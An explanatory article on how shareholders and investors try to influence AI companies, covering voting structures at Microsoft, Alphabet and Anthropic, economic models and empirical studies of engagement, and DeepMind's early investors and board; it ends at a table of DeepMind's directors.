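# Shareholder Engagement and Investor Activism on AI Risk

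## How owners can influence a company

Shareholder engagement is an investor's effort to change how a company behaves while keeping its shares. The usual means are letters, meetings and votes. Investor activism is a looser term for the more public and combative forms of engagement. Investors have long used both to influence companies on executive pay, climate and working conditions, and some now use them on artificial intelligence. These include venture investors who negotiated seats on the boards of private AI laboratories, Catholic religious orders that file requests at Microsoft's annual meeting, union funds that have done the same at Apple, and asset managers that vote the shares bought with millions of people's savings.

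Some investors hold shares to change what a company does through their influence as owners. Others hold them as a bet that the price will rise, or as a hedge, so that gains on the shares can offset losses AI might cause them elsewhere.

### Shares and votes

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It gives its holder a claim on the company's profits, through dividends or a higher sale price, and often a vote at the annual shareholder meeting. Shareholders do not run the business, but they can vote on the matters put to them at the meeting. A listed company sends them a proxy statement beforehand. Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025) lists the votes for its December 2025 meeting, in which shareholders were asked to elect twelve directors, approve executive pay on an advisory basis, confirm the choice of auditor, approve a stock plan and vote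 on six requests from other shareholders.

Each Microsoft share has one vote. Other companies issue several classes of stock with different rights, usually called dual-class shares even when there are more than two. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has three classes, but the voting instructions in its *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) cover only two. The third, Class C, has a claim on profits but no vote at the meeting. It makes up about 45% of the company's shares, based on the share counts in Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026).

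Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, went further when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its prospectus for that sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), set out five classes of shares. The table also draws on Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
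| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes, the same as Class A | None, except where the law requires one |
| F | One share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own | No | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake | No | Elects a majority of the board and nothing else |
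| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

Ownership and voting power are almost completely separate at Anthropic. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owns only about 2% of the company, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. Yet he and the other six founders together outvote everyone else on general matters. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A stock that their votes would generally not change any outcome. However, if most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A holders.

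Unequal voting rights have become common among new listings. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida whose data Lichtenberg cites, found that 41% of all US initial public offerings in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

### What a board does and who chooses it

The board of directors supervises the company on behalf of its owners. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, reviews strategy, and monitors the main risks, usually through committees. In October 2025 Alphabet's board added a Risk and Compliance Committee to oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. John Hennessy, the board's chair, linked the change to the issues new technology raises as generative AI spreads.

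Investors who gain a voice on a company's board may not gain a say in the decisions that matter most for safety, such as whether to release a model. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that at OpenAI, the chief executive or a designated alternative decides whether a model is safe enough to release. A safety committee at the non-profit that controls OpenAI can halt a release. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that Anthropic seems to have no explicit mandate to send such decisions to its board.

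At most listed companies, the existing board nominates the candidates for the next board, generally one for each seat. Microsoft nominated twelve candidates for twelve seats in 2025, and Alphabet ten for ten in 2026. Shareholders vote on each candidate every year. A Microsoft director needs a majority of the votes cast. Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* require a majority of the voting power present at the meeting, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

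Shareholders can also nominate rival candidates for the board. As Ising, Mueller and colleagues explain in *Considerations for Shareholder Proposals in a Post-Rule 14a-8 World*, state corporate law allows this, though the company's own rules may require advance notice. To win, a challenger must then persuade the holders of many shares, which costs money.

Directors owe their duty to the company and its shareholders as a whole, so a director nominated by one investor may not put that investor's interests first. Directors of a public benefit corporation, the legal form of both Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm, have a broader duty to balance profit, the interests of the people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. This gives a board some legal protection if it puts safety ahead of returns. It also weakens the complaint of any investor who wants returns to come first.

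### Private and listed companies

A private company's shares do not trade on an exchange. Its owners are mostly founders, employees and investors who bought directly from the company. Those investors negotiate their influence in their investment contracts, where they may ask for a board seat, the right to send an observer, regular information or a veto over certain decisions. Their bargaining power is greatest just before they invest, since a company short of cash has strong reason to accept their terms, and it tends to shrink once other funders want to invest. Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture firm Spark Capital, sat on Anthropic's board in October 2026, according to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

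Ellen Aprill, a tax-law scholar who has followed OpenAI's restructuring, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company like OpenAI governs itself because the law requires it to disclose so little.

A listed company sells shares to anyone, and every buyer of a given class gets the same terms, without negotiation. Shareholders can influence the company by voting at the annual meeting, talking with executives and directors, and applying public pressure. Listing also forces a company to disclose more, including who controls it, and Anthropic's prospectus is a good example of how much that can reveal. Anthropic went public over three days, pricing its shares at $83 on 18 November, with trading on the Nasdaq due to start the next day (Anthropic, 2026). By the close of the offering on 20 November, investors had bought 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

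Public pressure gives small shareholders more influence than their shares alone would. In 2025 sixty investors with about $80 million of Microsoft stock backed a request for a report on whether the company's human rights checks work, including checks on how armies use its AI and cloud services. Outside shareholders owned $3.6 trillion of Microsoft stock at the end of that year, according to Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), so the sponsors held roughly 0.002% of it. The request won more than 26% of the votes. The Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, a Catholic order, and 55 other shareholders, with more than $300 million of stock between them, then filed the request again for the meeting on 8 December 2026. Six weeks before the vote, Investor Advocates for Social Justice sent the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public statement supporting the request,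 *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026).

### The methods, from weakest to strongest

1. A letter. Any shareholder can write to the board, in private or through the press. The company need not reply.

2. A meeting. The investor puts questions to executives or directors and hears answers. The company decides whom to see, and size helps: at Microsoft the lead independent director and the head of the pay committee hold continuing talks with a selection of the large institutional investors. Alphabet reports that it passes on to its board what shareholders tell it.

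3. A shareholder proposal. This is a request that one owner puts to a vote of all the owners at the annual meeting. It is usually advisory, which means that the board may decline to act even if a majority supports it. An SEC regulation, Rule 14a-8, makes US companies print qualifying proposals in their proxy statements. The SEC is moving to withdraw from that role, and Microsoft has agreed to preserve the right through 2027, as Holloway (2026) reported in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*.

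4. A vote against directors. Shareholders who dislike how a company handles a risk can oppose the people responsible for overseeing it. Since the SEC changed its rules in 2021, campaigners can actively collect other shareholders' votes against a company's candidates, a tactic known as a "vote no" campaign. A lost proposal embarrasses a company in general, while a poor result in an election attaches to a named person.

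5. An observer right. A board observer attends meetings and receives the papers but has no vote. Paul Christiano, a director of the OpenAI Foundation, observes the board of OpenAI's commercial company in this way. The observer learns of plans before they are final and can argue about them in the room.

6. A board seat. A director does all that an observer does and also votes, including on who runs the company. One director is still one vote, and Anthropic's board has seven places.

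7. Control. The holder of control can choose most or all of the directors and so, at one remove, the management. The OpenAI Foundation has this power over OpenAI: it owns 26% of the commercial company and may appoint and remove every one of its directors.

This order ranks the methods by formal power. In practice, much depends on who uses them. A private letter from an asset manager with 5% of the shares may achieve more than a proposal from a holder with a few thousand dollars' worth. Formal control can also fail. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure.

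The list also covers both public and private companies. Ordinary buyers on the stock market can use the first four methods but rarely the last three, which mostly go to founders and to early investors who negotiated for them. Timing therefore matters for anyone who wants to influence an AI laboratory, because it is easiest to ask for a board seat before the company goes public.

### Who holds the votes at the main AI companies

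The founders of Alphabet and Meta control their companies through special shares that concentrate voting power in their hands. In *Generative AI is in the crosshairs at Meta and Alphabet annual meetings*, Goldman (2024) therefore judged that AI proposals there were unlikely to pass, but that strong support could still send management a message. The founders can also defeat votes against directors. Other shareholders can only try to persuade management or embarrass it with a large minority vote.

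Unlike the two founder-controlled companies, Microsoft has no founder or family with a majority. It had 7.4 billion shares in July 2026, all with equal votes, and the largest blocks belong to institutions. Vanguard, which manages index funds for ordinary savers, held 8.95% at the end of 2023, according to *The Vanguard Group 13D and 13G filings for Microsoft Corporation*. A proposal could in principle win if enough such institutions backed it, so the voting habits of a few fund managers matter more at Microsoft than at either of those companies.

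Anthropic was private until November 2026, and insiders still control it now that it trades. It is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, meaning that one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. The trust fills four of the seven board seats, and the founders decide the other three. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders will largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and that they can overrule the trust with the employees' support. Either way, public shareholders get a share of the profits but very little influence over how the company is run.

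### Catastrophic risk and other AI harms

Most investor activism on AI concerns misinformation, biased decisions, loss of privacy, lost jobs and the use of AI in surveillance, rather than catastrophic risk, which is the possibility that AI causes deaths on a mass scale or escapes human control. The six shareholder requests at Microsoft in 2025 dealt with a European security programme, censorship by generative AI, the use of data to train AI, data centres in countries with poor human rights records, human rights checks, and AI tools for oil and gas producers. The AI proposals at Meta and Alphabet in 2024 were about misinformation, and one at Apple that year was about workers.

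There are practical reasons for this pattern. A shareholder proposal in the United States may run to only 500 words, and its sponsors have to convince fund managers who read hundreds of them. Sponsors can cite evidence of harms that have already happened. The Microsoft human rights campaign, for example, could cite the company's own finding that the Israeli military had stored mass surveillance data on Palestinians in its cloud. Sponsors have no comparable incident to cite for a catastrophe that has not occurred. A catastrophe would also mainly harm people who own no shares in the company, which makes it hard to present as a threat to shareholders' returns.

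Even a company that talks about AI risk may say little about it to investors. Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz found the mentions brief and thought the company was playing down the danger to sound like a normal business.

The two kinds of harm need separate evidence. A 26% vote for a report on human rights measures investors' views on human rights and should not be counted as support for limits on dangerous models. The two kinds of harm do overlap somewhat. Boardroom Alpha, a governance-data firm, listed ten shareholder proposals for Alphabet's 2026 meeting. Most dealt with subjects such as climate, water, privacy and misinformation, but one concerned the board's oversight of AI. Directors with a clear duty to oversee AI would have to answer for the worst outcomes as well as the everyday ones, whatever the proposal's sponsors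 intended.

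## Whether pressure from owners changes companies

Investors have pressed companies over pay, takeover defences and climate policy for decades, so most of the evidence on whether such pressure works comes from outside AI. Economists have also modelled when it should work. Owners seem able to get companies to grant modest requests, but under conditions that the main AI companies often don't meet.

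### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond when an organisation disappoints them. They can leave, as customers do when they stop buying a firm's products, which he called "exit", or they can complain to the management or some other authority, which he called "voice". *Effective Voice* (2020), a paper on online communities, recounts that he began with makers of consumer goods and soon extended the idea to politics and social life.

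Exit means selling shares or refusing to buy them, and voice means engaging with the company. The two can work together, since a company has more reason to listen to an owner who may sell. But a shareholder who has sold can no longer vote, so Alphabet or Microsoft shareholders who worry about AI must decide which approach is more likely to help.

### Why voting does better than selling in theory

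*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares the two strategies in a mathematical model where each firm can be dirty or clean. A dirty firm does harm worth h to society, which it can avoid by paying a fixed cost d. If h is greater than d, society is better off when the firm cleans up.

The harm is spread over so many people that nobody notices their own share, so purely selfish investors would do nothing. Broccardo and colleagues assume that some investors care a little about everyone else, and count effects on other people at a fraction, λ (lambda), of their full value. An investor with a λ of 0.01 would give up one cent to bring other people a dollar of benefit.

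Now suppose the shareholders hold a binding vote on whether their firm should become clean. An investor who owns a share s of the firm bears s × d of the cost. The other shareholders bear the rest, and the world gains h. The investor votes for the clean option if

λ × [h − (1 − s) × d] > s × d

For someone who owns the whole firm, s is 1 and the condition becomes λh > d. With a λ of 0.01, that owner would clean up only if the harm were more than 100 times the cost. As s approaches zero, so does the investor's own loss, and anyone with a λ above zero votes for the clean option whenever the harm h exceeds the cost d. So if a majority of shareholders hold small, diversified stakes and care even slightly about others, the vote produces the best result for society.

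Broccardo and colleagues illustrate this with the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 chose to pollute the Ohio River with a toxic substance called PFOA instead of incinerating it. Incineration would have cost $19 million, and the pollution did about $350 million of harm. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of the company, so incineration would have cost it $3.8 million, which would have been worthwhile to the family only if it valued a dollar of benefit to others at more than about a cent. Incineration would have cost a person with $500,000 spread across the whole US stock market 19 cents. The calculation is hypothetical, and Broccardo and colleagues have no evidence that the family took part in the decision.

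When concerned investors sell their shares in dirty firms, the share price falls, which gives managers a reason to clean up. But the lower price attracts buyers who do not care about the harm, and their purchases partly reverse the fall. *Exit vs. Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2020), a shorter account of the model, concludes that if 10% of investors divest, fewer than 10% of firms become clean. Divesting also costs the seller something, so only the most concerned investors do it, and the model predicts that nobody sells unless some of them would pay most of the clean-up cost on their own. The historical record fits this reasonably well. *Exit vs. Voice* cites a 1999 study by Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, which found that divestment from apartheid South Africa had no effect on the share prices of South African companies.

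Exit works better than voting if most shareholders are purely selfish, because then a vote changes nothing. It also makes news each time a well-known institution joins in, while a vote makes news twice at most. Exit may have more effect outside the stock market. Broccardo and colleagues cite a review which found that refusing to hold listed shares barely affects prices beyond the very short term, but that exit from other kinds of asset can raise a company's cost of capital. On that evidence, a venture fund that declines to back a private AI laboratory may do more than a pension fund that sells its Alphabet shares, so long as other funders do not step in.

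Employees can exit too, and in the model their boycott succeeds more easily than one by customers when the firm depends on people who are hard to replace. AI laboratories rely heavily on a small pool of researchers, and OpenAI's employees showed how much pressure they could apply when they revolted over Sam Altman's dismissal.

### What the model leaves out

The result depends on shareholder votes that can decide what a company does. Most shareholder proposals in the United States are advisory, and founders outvote everyone else at Meta and Alphabet. Broccardo and colleagues name Mark Zuckerberg's majority at Facebook as a case where engagement is infeasible. They also say that founders who expect this kind of pressure may protect themselves by adopting dual-class shares, which fairly describes Anthropic's listing. Of the large AI developers, Microsoft comes closest to the company in the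 model.

Someone also has to pay to put the question to a vote, and no small shareholder has a financial reason to. The economists propose a green fund that charges its investors a fee and spends the money on proposals. In the DuPont case, if a proposal cost $1 million, the fund would attract people who valued a dollar of benefit to others at more than about 0.3 cents. That threshold is still low, but the fund's proposals pass only if a majority of the other shareholders care at least a little about benefits to others.

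In the model, everyone knows how large the harm is. Researchers could later estimate the harm from PFOA using court documents, but there is no agreed estimate for a catastrophe caused by AI. Two equally public-spirited shareholders may vote in opposite ways because one thinks the danger is a thousand times more likely than the other does. Managers usually know more than shareholders about what a safety measure would achieve, but their pay and jobs depend on the company, so they have a reason to present the trade-off in the company's favour.

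The model also assumes that a firm that becomes clean keeps making the same amount of the same product, so nobody else has to fill a gap. This assumption matters more for AI than for pollution, because an AI company that delays a dangerous system leaves room for a rival to release one. Winning a shareholder vote at one company might therefore reduce the total risk by much less than h, or hardly at all.

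In a published response to the paper, the law professor Jeffrey Gordon (2021) pointed out its premise, taken from earlier work by Hart and Zingales, that a firm can sometimes provide a public good more cheaply than the government can. This seems plausible for AI safety, since a developer can test its own model before release for far less than it would cost a regulator to undo the damage afterwards. It is less plausible for problems such as an arms race between developers, which no single company can solve.

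### The free-rider problem

Even if engagement would pay for itself many times over, the investors best placed to do it may have little reason to try. A hypothetical fund manager holds 5% of a $3 trillion company for its clients and charges them 0.03% of their assets a year. If the manager pays for engagement that makes the company 0.1% more valuable, the gain is $3 billion. The clients' share is $150 million, but the manager's fees rise by only $45,000 a year.

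| Who gains | How much |
| --- | --- |
| The manager's clients | $150 million |
| All the other shareholders | $2.85 billion |
| The manager, in extra fees | $45,000 a year |

The clients would want the manager to spend several million dollars to gain $150 million. But the manager pays for the work out of fees and would lose money by spending more than about $450,000, the present value of an extra $45,000 a year forever at a 10% discount rate. The other shareholders collect 95% of the gain without paying for any of the work.

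*Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (Bebchuk and Hirst, 2019) applies this reasoning to the three largest index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. An index fund holds every company in a list such as the S&P 500, in proportion to each company's size. The three managers together cast about 25% of the votes at S&P 500 companies, and in 2019 they had more than 1,000 holdings worth at least $1 billion each. In the paper's example, a manager that raises the value of a $1 billion stake by $1 million receives an extra $1,000 a year in fees. All those future fees, discounted at 10% a year, are worth $10,000 today, or 1% of the gain.

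Competition does not give index fund managers a reason to monitor companies, because rival funds that track the same index own the same companies. If one manager's work raises share prices, its rivals' funds rise by the same amount, so its performance looks no better than theirs. Bebchuk and Hirst found that the three managers spent a negligible fraction of their fee income on monitoring companies and held private talks with only a small proportion of them.

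Bebchuk and Hirst argue that index fund managers have reasons to side with company executives. A manager may want the company's business, and a holder of 5% or more takes on costly legal obligations if it pushes too hard. Large managers also fear that politicians will restrict them if they seem to be running corporate America. Bebchuk and Hirst acknowledge that other scholars (Fisch, Hamdani and Solomon; Kahan and Rock) rate index funds' oversight much more highly. They also accept that professional duty and a wish to look responsible can push managers to do more oversight than their fees would justify.

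A request that cost the company money would also have little effect on the manager's fees. If the manager in the invented example persuaded the company to delay a product and the shares fell by 0.1%, the manager's fees would fall by only $45,000 a year. Fees therefore give it almost no reason to press for AI safety or to oppose it. Its relations with clients, executives and politicians probably influence its decisions more.

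### The universal owner

A universal owner is an investor so widely diversified that when one company harms others, the investor's own portfolio loses value. Large pension funds and index funds come close to being universal owners. Suppose a fund owns 5% of every listed company, and a listed AI developer launches a product that adds $20 billion to the developer's value but causes $50 billion of fraud losses at listed banks and retailers. The fund gains $1 billion on the developer and loses $2.5 billion on the banks and retailers. It would be better off if the developer fixed the product, even if the fund's managers cared little about the victims.

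The argument of Broccardo and colleagues requires investors to care about other people, while the universal-owner argument allows them to be entirely selfish. The universal-owner argument covers fewer harms, however, because an invasion of privacy or a biased decision counts only to the extent that it lowers some company's profits.

Catastrophic risk gives diversified shareholders their strongest reason to press companies on safety. Diversification protects investors from losses that hit some companies and spare others, but not from a disaster that kills people on a mass scale, which would hit nearly all companies at once. Suppose a safety measure would cost a $3 trillion developer $1 billion, and a catastrophe would wipe out every listed company in the world, worth $100 trillion in total. A shareholder who owns only the developer gains from the measure if it cuts the chance of catastrophe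 by more than 1 in 3,000, while one who owns the same fraction of every company gains if it cuts the chance by more than 1 in 100,000. These numbers are invented, but the ratio between the two thresholds depends only on the developer's share of the stock market's total value.

The objection that investors look only a few years ahead applies less to index funds than to the people who run them. The funds cannot sell a company while it remains in the index, and their managers call themselves the ultimate long-term investors. But clients and employers judge a manager against its rivals, and a catastrophe would hit every rival equally, so a manager who ignored the risk would never fall behind. The fee problem also applies. A manager with 5% of that $100 trillion, charging 0.03%, earns $1.5 billion a year, so cutting the chance of losing that income by 1 in 100,000 is worth $15,000 a year.

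Legal duties also make it harder for owners to change companies. US regulation requires asset managers to vote in the best interests of their clients, but a manager usually runs many funds whose clients have different interests. A safety measure that benefits investors in a whole-market fund might hurt investors in a technology fund. Directors owe their duty to their own company, so they cannot easily sacrifice its profits to protect their shareholders' stakes in other companies, such as banks and retailers.

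Individual savers, who would ultimately bear the loss, each own a tiny share. Someone with $500,000 invested across the whole US market owns about one hundred-millionth of each company. Voting takes that person almost no time or money, which is why it works so well in the model of Broccardo and colleagues, but a campaign to persuade thousands of other shareholders takes a great deal of both.

A universal owner also owns the companies that profit from AI. Any slowdown would hurt its holdings in chipmakers, cloud providers and every business that hopes to cut costs with AI. It will favour caution only if it thinks the risk is large enough to outweigh these losses. It can vote at Microsoft but not at a laboratory that remains private or belongs to a foreign state.

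### What one investor's records show

*Active Ownership* (Karakaş 2015) summarises a study by Oğuzhan Karakaş, Elroy Dimson and Xi Li of the records of a large institutional investor that was committed to responsible investment and had engaged with 613 listed US companies between 1999 and 2009. The records contained 2,152 sequences of engagement, each a series of contacts with one company on one subject. The investor counted a sequence as a success if the company made the change it wanted.

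The investor's requests succeeded 18% of the time. The success rate was 24% for requests about corporate governance, such as how the company chooses its directors, and 13% for requests about environmental or social matters. Environmental and social requests also took more contacts, 3.7 per sequence compared with 2.2 for governance requests. Successful requests took an average of nearly a year and a half from first contact.

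Engagements were more likely to succeed when the company cared about its reputation and had the capacity to make the change, and when the investor worked with others. Over the following year, shares in the companies the investor contacted rose by 2.3% more than those of companies of similar size. This extra gain was 7.1% after successful engagements, and there was none after failed ones, which suggests that failed engagements did not harm shareholders.

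These figures cannot show that the investor caused the changes. A fund manager can often guess what a company already plans to do and look more effective by asking for it, so a record of successes may reflect good forecasting rather than influence. *The Impact of Climate Engagement* (Heeb and Kölbel, 2024) raises this objection to all the earlier literature and reports an experiment designed to avoid the problem.

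### A randomised experiment with letters

Florian Heeb and Julian Kölbel worked with a company that publishes climate indices, which are lists of shares that funds can copy. Under the publisher's public rules, companies without an approved climate target would lose weight in the indices each year and drop out by 2030. The Science Based Targets initiative, an independent organisation, approves the targets and keeps a public register of them.

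In early 2022, 1,227 companies in the index provider's indices had no target, and the provider had enough staff to write to 300 of them. Heeb and Kölbel chose the 300 at random within each country, and the other 927 received no letter. The provider's chief executive wrote to the chair of each chosen company's board, explained the rule and asked the company to commit to a target by the end of the year. A year later Heeb and Kölbel checked the public register.

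By then 63 of the 300 companies that received a letter (21.0%) had committed to a target or set one, as had 146 of the 927 in the comparison group (15.7%). Heeb and Kölbel (2025) gave these counts in a conference presentation of the study. If the letter did nothing, a gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The letter therefore seems to have produced roughly one extra commitment for every 19 sent, though the data are consistent with anything from a 6% to a 64% increase in a company's chance of committing.

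Later data suggest that companies did more than make promises. *Index Provider Engagement and Climate Action* (Kölbel and Heeb, 2024), an updated summary of the experiment, reported that the gap had grown to 6.4 percentage points within two years, and that the letter cut companies' reported carbon emissions by about 18% after four years. It found no effect on the companies' value. This is the best available evidence that outside financial pressure can change what companies do, because the random choice of companies rules out the forecasting explanation.

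Heeb and Kölbel caution against generalizing from the result. The request was specific, and the cost of meeting it was reasonable. It came from a chief executive and reminded companies of a penalty already in the rules. The study also excluded 63 companies that a larger investor coalition, Climate Action 100+, was already pressing, so the result does not cover the world's biggest emitters. The index provider was not a shareholder, though investors with trillions of dollars in assets licensed its indices.

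### Votes that passed or failed by a whisker

Another method compares companies where a shareholder proposal narrowly passed with companies where one narrowly failed. A company where a proposal won 50.1% of the vote is probably much like one where a proposal won 49.9%, so any later difference between them may be the effect of the vote.

*The Vote Is Cast* (Cuñat, Gine and Guadalupe, 2012) used this method on 3,984 corporate governance proposals at large US companies between 1997 and 2007. On the day of the meeting, companies where a proposal narrowly passed gained 1.3% in value compared with companies where one narrowly failed. Passed proposals don't always take effect, so the gain from adopting one should be larger, and the paper estimates it at 2.8%. Companies also made fewer acquisitions and spent less on capital projects after a proposal passed, so the votes seem to have changed how managers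 behaved.

Flammer (2015), in *Does Corporate Social Responsibility Lead to Superior Financial Performance?*, applied the method to proposals on social responsibility and found a similar pattern. Share prices rose when such a proposal narrowly passed, and labour productivity and sales growth improved afterwards. She cautions that proposals decided by close votes differ from others, so the result may not hold for social responsibility proposals in general.

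Both studies assume that luck decides close votes, which may not be true. Bach and Metzger (2019), in *How Close Are Close Shareholder Votes?*, examined proposals from 2003 to 2016 and found that management won far more of the close ones than chance would explain. Managers who expect a tight vote can lobby for the last few percent. If they do, the companies where management loses narrowly may be those with weaker or less determined managers, which might explain the later differences. Cuñat and colleagues checked that companies just above and below the voting threshold were similar on many measures. This answers part of the criticism, but a manager's skill at lobbying is hard to measure.

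Cuñat and colleagues also cite Ertimur, Ferri and Stubben, who found that companies carried out 31.1% of the proposals that passed and 3.2% of those that failed. Proposals to remove takeover defences passed 53% of the time between 1997 and 2007, while proposals about the make-up of the board, the nearest equivalent to asking for directors with AI expertise, passed 8.8% of the time.

### Engagement since the backlash

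*The Quiet and the Compliant* (2026), a study of how companies operate in high-risk places, accepts that shareholder engagement has improved companies' performance on environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues. But it points out that the research mostly predates the peak of the political campaign against ESG investing in the United States.

Broccardo and colleagues report that the share of environmental and social proposals winning a majority rose from 3% in 2016 to 12% in 2020 and 20% in the first half of 2021. A share that can rise this fast depends heavily on the mood of large investors, and it can fall just as quickly.

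*Climate Risk Engagements*, a study of one of the world's largest institutional investors, found that the backlash led the investor to press fewer companies on climate, especially in industries where climate matters less to profits. The companies it did engage were more likely afterwards to adopt approved climate targets and disclose climate information. The investor chose which companies to contact, so the forecasting objection applies here too, although the result agrees with the randomised experiment. Investors seem even more likely to stop pressing companies about a catastrophe that may never happen, because its link to any one company's profits is weaker still.

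Other recent work is more sceptical. Atta Darkua, Glossner and colleagues found that climate-conscious institutions lowered the emissions of their portfolios mostly by moving money towards cleaner companies. They found only early signs that investors had engaged with the largest emitters over the longer term, and doubted that investor-led initiatives do much to cut emissions. Academic experts seem similarly doubtful about funds that shift money in this way. In *Beliefs About the Climate Impact of Green Investing*, Heeb, Kölbel and Weder (2025) asked experts and retail investors how much of an average person's carbon footprint a €10,000 green investment would offset. The experts' median answer was 2% and their most common answer was zero, while the retail investors' median answer was 10%.

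It is also unclear whether investors achieve more by acting together. Hastreiter (2024) describes the effectiveness of investor coalitions as largely untested. Climate Action 100+ brought together investors with $68 trillion in assets, and many of the companies it pressed set targets. But it chose some of the world's most heavily criticised polluters, which governments and the public were also pressing, so it is hard to tell how much the coalition contributed.

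### Which findings could apply to AI companies

The randomised experiment is the easiest to apply to AI. An investor could ask an AI developer to publish a safety framework, let outside evaluators test its models before release, or make a board committee responsible for AI. Like the climate request, each of these is specific and cheap relative to the company's income. The experiment offers much less support for asking a company to hold back a model that its rivals are about to release, because holding it back could cost billions.

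The penalty is harder to apply to AI developers. The climate indices were based on EU rules, so other providers offered similar indices, and an independent register showed who had complied. An index that marked down AI developers for poor safety would need an equivalent standard and someone to check compliance. The largest AI companies also know that they make up so much of the stock market that a fund that dropped them would soon have different returns from the market.

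Another problem is the small number of AI developers. A letter that raises the chance of a commitment by 5 percentage points is worth sending to 300 companies, where it would produce about 15 extra commitments on average, but sent to five AI developers it would produce only about 0.25. With so few companies, investors have to be far more persuasive than a letter, which means holding repeated meetings and finding allies. The records that Karakaş and colleagues studied suggest that even this usually fails, and that success takes more than a year, during which a developer may release several new models.

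However, the big AI companies have some of the traits associated with success in those records. They sell to the public, care about their reputation, and can afford the changes. The studies of close votes apply less well to them, because a founder-controlled company will have a close vote only if its founders allow it, and the Microsoft human rights request, which won 26%, was far from close. Those studies also measured gains to shareholders, and a 2.8% rise in the share price is no evidence that people who own no shares are better protected from catastrophic risk.

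All of these studies concern listed companies with thousands of owners. None tested what an investor with a board seat can do at a small private laboratory that still needs investors' money.

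## DeepMind's early investors and the safety board promised by Google

DeepMind is the earliest case of people buying into an AI company partly because they feared what it might build. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the laboratory in London in 2010. It was small, private and short of money, so its investors had a kind of access that studies of listed companies do not cover. Google bought it in January 2014 for about $600 million and promised a board to oversee the safety and ethics of its work, but the board met only once.

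### Who invested, and why

DeepMind's first large investor was Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture firm. Hassabis later recalled that Thiel had never invested outside the United States and wanted DeepMind to move to Silicon Valley, until the founders persuaded him otherwise. Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* lists the main holdings at the time of the sale, from the company's annual return.

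| Holder | Shares | Part of the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% |
| Elon Musk | 505,051 | 3.1% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 13,126 | 0.1% |

The title is a little misleading. The fund owned more than any one founder, but the three founders together had 30.7%.

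Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, held much less. He has said that his fund skipped DeepMind's first round of investment, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1%, though many accounts place him among the first backers. The filings at Companies House, the British company register, fit his version. Luke Nosek of Founders Fund became a director in February 2011. The register recorded Tallinn's appointment in January 2012, together with an issue of new shares dated 28 December 2011 and a resolution on the company's articles (its internal rules).

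Tallinn invested because he was worried about AI. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he told Semafor. Its article, *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, traces his concern to March 2009, when he spent four hours in an airport restaurant with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned early and insistently about the dangers of AI. Kahn (2020), in *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, says instead that the DeepMind investment awakened Tallinn's fear. Semafor's order of events is more likely, because the meeting it describes took place the year before DeepMind existed.

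Investing to displace careless investors makes sense if a company can easily raise what it needs, because the founders then take the same amount either way and only the investors differ. If money is scarce, an investor worried about AI risk adds to the total and the laboratory grows faster. DeepMind may have been closer to the second situation. According to Phillips (2026), in *Why Demis Hassabis Ignored Elon Musk and Sold DeepMind to Google*, venture backers had gone back on funding commitments by January 2014, though this is a stock-market commentary and not strong evidence.

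Musk gave a similar reason for his stake. He told CNBC in June 2014 that he had invested in AI companies to keep an eye on a technology he thought could turn out to be dangerous, not for the return. Thiel's reasons are harder to establish, and the one demand that Hassabis describes was about the company's location.

### What a director with 1% could do

Tallinn was a director of DeepMind from 23 December 2011 to 24 January 2014, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)*. Readers can reconstruct the whole board from the same register.

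| Period | Founders | Other directors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February to December 2011 | Hassabis | Luke Nosek, David Gammon |
| December 2011 to June 2013 | Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman | Nosek, Tallinn |
| June 2013 to January 2014 | Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman | Nosek, Tallinn, Bart Swanson |

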